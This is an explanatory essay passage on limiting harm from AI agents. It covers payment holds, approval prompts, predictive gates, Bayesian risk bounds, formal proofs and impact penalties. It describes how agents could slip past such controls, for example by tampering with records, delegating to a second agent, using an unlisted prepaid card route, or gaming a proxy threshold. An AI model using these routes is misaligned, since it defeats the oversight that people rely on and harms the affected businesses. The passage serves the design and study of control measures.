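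The table compares several policies on the assumption that 150 of the 200 payments use the payment tool, 30 are refunds, and 20 take the two slower routes. The third policy uses separate holds to bring each fast route up to two hours, assuming, as before, that staff get an alert at the agent's first step.

| Policy | Payments held per day | Length of hold | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
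| Hold everything at settlement for a day | 200 | 24 hours | 200 |
| Hold everything at settlement for two hours | 200 | 2 hours | 17 |
| Hold only the two fast routes | 180 | 1 hour 55 minutes for payments, 1 hour 20 minutes for refunds | 14 |
| Hold only payments that exceed a daily total | 10 | 24 hours | 10 |

The single two-hour hold keeps only about three more payments waiting than the two separate holds do, and it also covers every route to the bank that nobody has listed. Extending the hold to a full day would keep far more payments waiting, with little benefit to staff who need only two hours.

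Little's law also applies to amounts of money. At an average of $1,500 a payment, $300,000 leaves each day, so a one-day hold keeps $300,000 waiting. If the company could earn 6% a year on that money elsewhere, the hold would cost $18,000 a year, and a two-hour hold would cost $1,500. The true cost may be lower because the money is still in the company's account. Singapore's banks likewise keep paying interest on held funds. Late payment often does more harm than the lost earnings, and the association advises customers to plan urgent transactions, such as share purchases, in advance.

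Reviewing an alert takes the same staff time whether the hold lasts two hours or 24. At six minutes each, 200 alerts a day take 20 hours and ten take one hour. The smaller workload favors holding only unusual totals, but the company must then let payments below the limit leave without review. Gan reports that a substantial number of the transactions banks flag are legitimate, so even with a selective hold, much of the review time goes to harmless cases.

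Staged execution can reduce the number of approval prompts. Zhao (2026), in *Aegis OS*, applied different approval rules to the logs of 52 real coding sessions with 28,087 tool calls. Asking about every change would have produced 14,974 prompts, while asking only at the commit would have produced 1,397. This helps reviewers who stop reading after the first 50 prompts. But each commit combines many changes. If a commit takes about 11 times as long to check as a single change, the agent interrupts reviewers less often but doesn't save them any time.

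Zhao also tested approvals that last for a limited period and cover later commits, which cut the prompts to 315. Such an approval reuses an earlier check, so it may cover a change that the reviewer would have refused. As an exception, Aegis OS always prompts for approval of files that can run automatically later, such as build scripts. Otherwise, a commit that looked like a small edit could start something much larger after the review had ended.

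Delays also affect the work that follows. When Cordon asked for approval in every workflow, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, an increase of 22.7%. The reported times imply that each approval took about 12 or 13 seconds, so the increase is a poor guide to the effect of a reviewer who needs two hours. If an agent makes 50 commits a day and each waits a day, 50 are waiting on average, and a reviewer may reject one that later commits build on. Atomix cancels a waiting batch if someone has since changed the information it relied on, and a longer wait leaves more time for such changes. For agents that work quickly on shared files, this lost work could well be a bigger problem than the wait itself.

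### Outcomes without a shared last step

A settlement hold works because a bank account has one official record, and money has not left the account until that record changes. Many harmful outcomes have nothing equivalent.

An agent can disclose a customer list in an email, a web request, a shared document or an answer to a user, and it can paraphrase the contents so that a filter does not recognize them. If the agent runs in a sandbox, the sandbox's boundary can serve as a shared last step, and Cordon treats even the final answer to the user as an effect to check. But the gate still has to recognize the information. Once somebody outside has the information, they can copy it without passing through the company's gates, and nobody can reverse the disclosure as a bank might reverse a payment.

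For disclosure, delaying a shared *first* step may be more useful. If the customer list exists in only one database, every route to disclosing it begins with reading that database. A hold on reading it would apply to every route, but would also delay every legitimate use of the list. The hold would not stop the agent from disclosing information it already has, just as removing a search tool did not stop some models from answering from memory.

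Persuasion is harder to delay because the outcome occurs in someone's mind. No single message completes it, and each message may be harmless alone. Often the best available option is to delay something the person does afterward, such as a bank transfer. Gan reports that in 79% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2025, victims made or authorized the transfers themselves. *Banks cannot fight modern scams with fragmented data* (Banks, 2026) puts the share above 80% in the first half of 2026. By the time a bank holds the transfer, the persuasion has worked. The association describes the 24 hours as a "cognitive break", but the person given that break has already been deceived and may still be in touch with the scammer. A colleague or relative who also received the alert might be better placed to object. When persuasion leads to a vote or a broken friendship instead of a payment, there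 is no transfer for a bank to delay.

Harm can also build up across systems with no common owner. Suppose the purchasing agents of 50 companies all cancel their orders with the same small supplier in one week, and the supplier fails. Each company's gate would record one ordinary cancellation. Counting the cancellations across all 50 companies would reveal the problem, but the companies would have to share their records and agree on who could impose a hold.

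Even one agent's work can lack a joint last step if it involves several outside services. Atomix can hold all the irreversible actions until the commit, but must then release them one at a time. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the work is left partly complete. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only support from the services themselves could prevent this. The 50 companies have no common commit, so a gate at any one of them would have to rely on a forecast of what the other 49 agents were about to do.

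## Predicting or proving outcomes before an agent acts

Some outcomes have no shared last step to delay, as with the 50 companies whose agents all drop the same small supplier. In these cases, a company can predict the outcome of each proposed action and hold the risky ones, or it can try to prove in advance that nothing its agent does will cause the outcome.

### A gate that works from forecasts

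A *predictive gate* takes the agent's history h and the action a that it proposes, estimates the probability that the outcome will follow, and holds the action if the estimate is above a threshold C:

hold a if P(outcome | h, a) > C

The path policies described earlier also return a number from 0 to 1, but it concerns whether a step breaks a rule, given what the agent has already done. A predictive gate estimates a future outcome. It could hold a cancellation because the supplier depends on the order, even though no rule forbids cancelling.

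*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind for agents that operate ordinary computer programs. In one of its cases, an agent gets a project running by changing the version of Python that the whole operating system uses. The change looks harmless, but other services need the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the system. The gate uses a language model as a *world model* to predict an action's immediate and longer-term effects. The model then lists the safety policies that these effects would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If every action the agent proposes scores above a threshold, the agent receives the predictions and has to propose something else.

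Chen and colleagues report safety performance above 97.6% on two sets of tests. They classify every attack in one set as a short-term risk, so the figure is weaker evidence about distant consequences, which are the reason for having a predictive gate.

### An upper bound on the risk

A forecast can also be wrong because the predictor's model of the world is wrong. Suppose three theories about the supplier fit what the company knows.

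| Theory | Plausibility given the data | Chance that a cancellation ruins the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| It has many other customers | 60% | 1% |
| It has a few | 30% | 5% |
| It depends on this order | 10% | 60% |

The average, weighted by plausibility, is 8.1%, so a gate with a 10% threshold would allow the cancellation, although the risk is 60% if the third theory is true.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the average with the forecast of a theory that is cautious but still plausible. Their first result assumes that the observations are independent draws from a process that never changes. The gate multiplies each theory's plausibility by the chance of harm under it and picks the theory with the largest product. Here the products are 0.006, 0.015 and 0.06, so it picks the third. Once there is enough data,

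P(harm | x, true theory) ≤ P(harm | x, chosen theory)

where x is the situation and the proposed action. The proof is short. With enough data, the true theory becomes the most plausible one. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its plausibility is no larger, so its chance of harm can't be smaller. But the result does not specify how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are not independent, because its own actions affect what it observes next. The second result drops that assumption. The gate ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps a theory if its plausibility is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In the table, those fractions are 1, 1/3 and 1/10. Setting α at 0.2 keeps two theories and gives a bound of 5%, while setting it at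 0.05 keeps all three and gives 60%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every moment and for every action, provided that

α < δ × (the true theory's probability before any data)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory's initial plausibility was 10%, α has to be below 0.005. If it was one in a million, α has to be below 0.00000005, and the gate may have to account for very far-fetched theories. Nobody knows which theory is true, so nobody can be sure that α is small enough. Both results also require that the system considers the true theory and uses exact plausibilities, which a realistic system could only approximate.

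Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple game. In each of up to 25 rounds, an agent picks one of ten options and receives a reward, but a reward above a certain size causes an explosion that ends the game. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories of how the rewards work, so the second result gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024. With α that close to zero, the gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. With α near 1, explosions were frequent, and the gate usually underestimated the danger of options that had an even chance of exploding. At intermediate values, the gate performed much like one that used the plain average.

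A threshold on single actions also does not limit the total risk. If 25 actions each have a 10% risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The system also has difficulty learning whether harm has occurred. As long as the records are accurate, no amount of data can distinguish the theory "the supplier failed" from the theory "the records show that the supplier failed". If an agent tampers with the records, the second will fit the data better. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough α will probably keep both theories under consideration until the tampering occurs. The gate could therefore block the first act of tampering if the true theory counts tampering as a harm.

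### What tests of predictive gates found

In November 2026, Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested the approach without the guarantees in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. Four models worked on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a gate that blocked risky actions until the model revised them. The table compares the first and third conditions on a scale from 0 to 100.

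| Model | Safety score, office tasks | Task completion, office tasks | Household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made every model safer on the office tasks, but three of the four completed somewhat less work. On the household tasks, only Gemini did better. The gate used about 6.3 times as many tokens on the office tasks and 3.2 times as many on the household ones.

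Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. They lowered the office safety score for two models and slightly raised it for the other two. GPT-5.6 Terra requested a forecast in a quarter of the office tasks and in none of the household tasks.

The researchers then tested whether the office gains came from foresight. When they replaced the explanations in Qwen's forecasts with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to do harm, so a gate can look safer just by obstructing the agent's work. A company that tries a predictive gate should compare it with one that holds the same share of actions at random.

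Correct forecasts weren't enough either. In one version, the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported what actually happened. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts, because later steps still caused violations.

Zhao and colleagues also scored the forecasts themselves, using records of past runs and seven prediction models. Several models became much worse at detecting risky actions when they predicted beyond the next action, even where their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. For harms that build up slowly, a gate that acts early leaves people plenty of time but has to rely on the least reliable forecasts, while one that waits for a reliable forecast may act too late.

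### Rare harms and false alarms

Overall accuracy hides these misses because most actions are harmless. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a gate that never holds anything is right 99.99% of the time.

The rarity of harmful actions also leads to many false alarms. Suppose the company's agents take a million actions, and a gate detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly holds 1% of the harmless ones.

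| | Held | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Of the 10,094 actions held, 95 are harmful, or fewer than one in 100. In general, if a share p of actions is harmful, the gate detects a share d of those, and it wrongly holds a share f of the rest,

share of holds that are justified = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

A gate that caught every harmful action would raise the share of holds that are justified only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise it to 8.7%. For half the holds to be justified, the gate could wrongly hold only about one in 10,500 harmless actions.

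Holding a harmless action costs much less than refusing it. A payment held for two hours still arrives, so 9,999 false alarms may be tolerable. But a refusal stops a harmful action by itself, whereas a hold stops it only if someone recognizes the harm in time. The next table uses invented costs: $10,000 for each harmful action that goes through, $50 to sort out each harmless action refused, and $6 to review each action held. The recognition rates are the two-thirds assumed earlier for finance staff and the 13.6% found among Anthropic's paid testers.

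| What happens to flagged actions | Cost of interruptions | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | $500,000 | $950,000 | $450,000 |
| Held, staff recognize two-thirds of harmful ones | $60,000 | $630,000 | $570,000 |
| Held, staff recognize 13.6% | $60,000 | $130,000 | $70,000 |

With these costs, holding is better than refusing only if staff recognize more than about 54% of the harmful actions. That is hard for people who see roughly 105 false alarms for every real one, given how quickly the testers' attention declined.

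A better argument for the hold is that it leaves time for a second, slower check. If that check cleared 95% of the harmless actions and kept 90% of the harmful ones flagged, staff would receive about 585 alerts instead of 10,094, and about one in seven would be real. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes.

### Proof as the alternative

A proof can cover every case, so it has no false alarm rate. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* here is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

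In the purchasing example, the world model would contain the four routes, their times and the alerts. The specification would be that money never leaves the account within two hours of an alert. The shortest-path calculation that compares D with T is then a proof that covers every sequence of steps in the model. If the model leaves out the prepaid card, the proof is still valid for the model, but the money can leave in 20 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, which is a more general form of the requirement to list every route.

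They also give a simple estimate of what an imperfect model costs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

At an error of 0.1% per step, this guarantees 99% over ten steps but only 37% over 1,000.

One objection to the whole program is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. For instance, it can allow for a range of possible human behavior without predicting which will occur, and the proof then has to hold for the whole range. They also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself show that accurate enough models are possible. This second reply seems insufficient, because an agent only needs a model good enough for one plan to work, while the defender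 needs one good enough to rule out every dangerous plan. An agent could also ruin a supplier by mistake, without having an accurate model.

*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, implies that no method can correctly determine for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever pay the supplier. Someone could then take any program that makes no payments and add a payment at the end. The new program would pay if and only if the original finishes, so checking it would reveal whether the original finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can determine that for all programs.

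This matters for an agent that writes its own programs, because no gate can correctly sort all of them into those that will cause the outcome and those that won't. But the theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, and it does not apply when a program's memory and input are firmly limited. A gate can also block every program it cannot prove safe. It will then block some harmless programs, but it will let no harmful ones through if its model and specification are right.

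### Every input to a bounded component

Proofs of this kind used to take specialists years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

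The starting point was *fuzz testing*, in which developers run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and wait for it to crash. Each test became a statement to prove, that for any input under 64 MB the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all. Claude wrote the proofs, and a separate program checked them.

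The proofs cover 239 points at which data enters the libraries. They assume a program that does one thing at a time, on a particular type of processor with a fixed amount of memory. They don't show that the libraries are free of other bugs, and Claude could not prove every target it attempted. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the entire run of a Linux program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor. That proof is about the machine code itself, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

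Given these results, it looks practical for the purchasing company to prove that the program connecting it to the bank never releases a payment before the hold expires, whatever request the program receives. The proof would not depend on predicting the agent's requests, so it would still hold after the agent is upgraded. It would cover only payments that pass through that program, so the agent could still pay with the prepaid card.

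To prove what will happen around a component as well as inside it, we would have to model customers, suppliers and other agents, and nobody has exact code for those. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models from experience, in a form that software can analyze and with measurable error. If that error could be kept small over many steps, proofs about the model could begin to serve as predictions of real outcomes, but the proposal is so far a research plan.

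### Limiting what an agent can change

Another approach tries to avoid naming the outcome. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) introduced a penalty on changes in what an agent would be able to achieve. The designers give the agent its real task and also a set of other goals, which it never pursues but uses as a measuring instrument. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's score for action a in situation s is

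R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q(i, s, a) − Q(i, s, nothing)|

R is the reward for the real task. Q(i, s, a) is the most the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, and "nothing" means taking no action. The sum runs over all the other goals, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose there are two other goals, and after doing nothing the agent could score 8 on the first and 6 on the second. After cancelling the supplier's contract, it could score 3 and 7. The scores change by 5 and 1, so the penalty is 6 multiplied by λ. Gains count as well as losses, so the penalty also discourages the agent from acquiring new powers. The other goals need not be well chosen. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes agents in simple test environments that did their task and avoided side effects even when the other goals were random.

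The method has several known weaknesses when used to delay outcomes. One is that the penalty measures what the agent *could* still achieve, which can differ from what will happen. If the agent schedules a payment for Friday and can cancel it until then, it could still keep the money, so scheduling the payment incurs almost no penalty. On Friday the payment goes through whether the agent carries on with other work or does nothing, so there is no penalty then either.

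The penalty also concerns the agent's own abilities. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out that an agent could build a second agent to act for it while its own abilities stayed much the same. The second agent with its own spending authority would therefore be a weakness here too. Similarly, one cancelled order would hardly change what each of the 50 companies' agents could achieve. Disclosing a customer list also takes almost nothing away from the agent, unless one of its other goals depends on who knows the list. Deliberately adding such a goal would mean naming the outcome after all.

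The weight λ is also hard to set. If it is too high, the agent does nothing useful, and if it is too low, the penalty has no effect. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight with one that adjusts during use and gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations, but someone still has to define what counts as a violation.

### Saying what the outcome is

"The agent's advice harmed the customer" is harder to define than "money has left the account." Dalrymple and colleagues explain that whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring an AI never to give advice it believes to be harmful would only replace this problem with that of finding out what the AI believes.

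Designers often fall back on a *proxy*, something measurable that usually accompanies the outcome. For example, the 50 companies might hold any cancellation that would bring the supplier's lost orders above 30% in a week. *Goodhart's law* is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone targets it. Agents that learned to avoid the hold could cut each order to a single unit instead of cancelling it, and the supplier would still fail.

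A specification written in a formal language can still be wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two members of a software verification firm, collects evidence of this from several research groups. When one AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, 89.5% were valid code, but only 60.5% kept the original meaning. In another case, a program had to formalize a deliberately false statement, that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The program declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the formal statement had no counterexamples and was therefore true, and a proof checker would accept it.

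A company could make the same kind of mistake with the rule "every payment marked for review waits two hours", which is provable if the software never marks any payment for review. Tolmach and Klaus work for a firm that sells expertise in writing specifications, so they have an interest in stressing how hard this is, but the examples don't depend on that interest.

Designers can consider several interpretations of the specification and act on the most cautious plausible one, as Bengio and colleagues do with theories of the world. This protects against relying on a wrong interpretation, but each extra one can cause the gate to hold more harmless actions, and false alarms are already its main problem. Designers can also choose a condition that is stricter than necessary but easy to check. For example, the rule "No message leaves the company without a two-hour wait" covers every disclosure by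 message without defining confidential information, but it also delays every ordinary email.

Delay can be much simpler to specify than refusal. A gate that refuses mistaken payments needs a definition of a mistake, but one that delays all payments needs only a definition of a payment, because people will judge during the wait which ones are mistaken. This advantage applies wherever the outcome passes through a recognizable event early enough before the harm, such as a transfer awaiting settlement.
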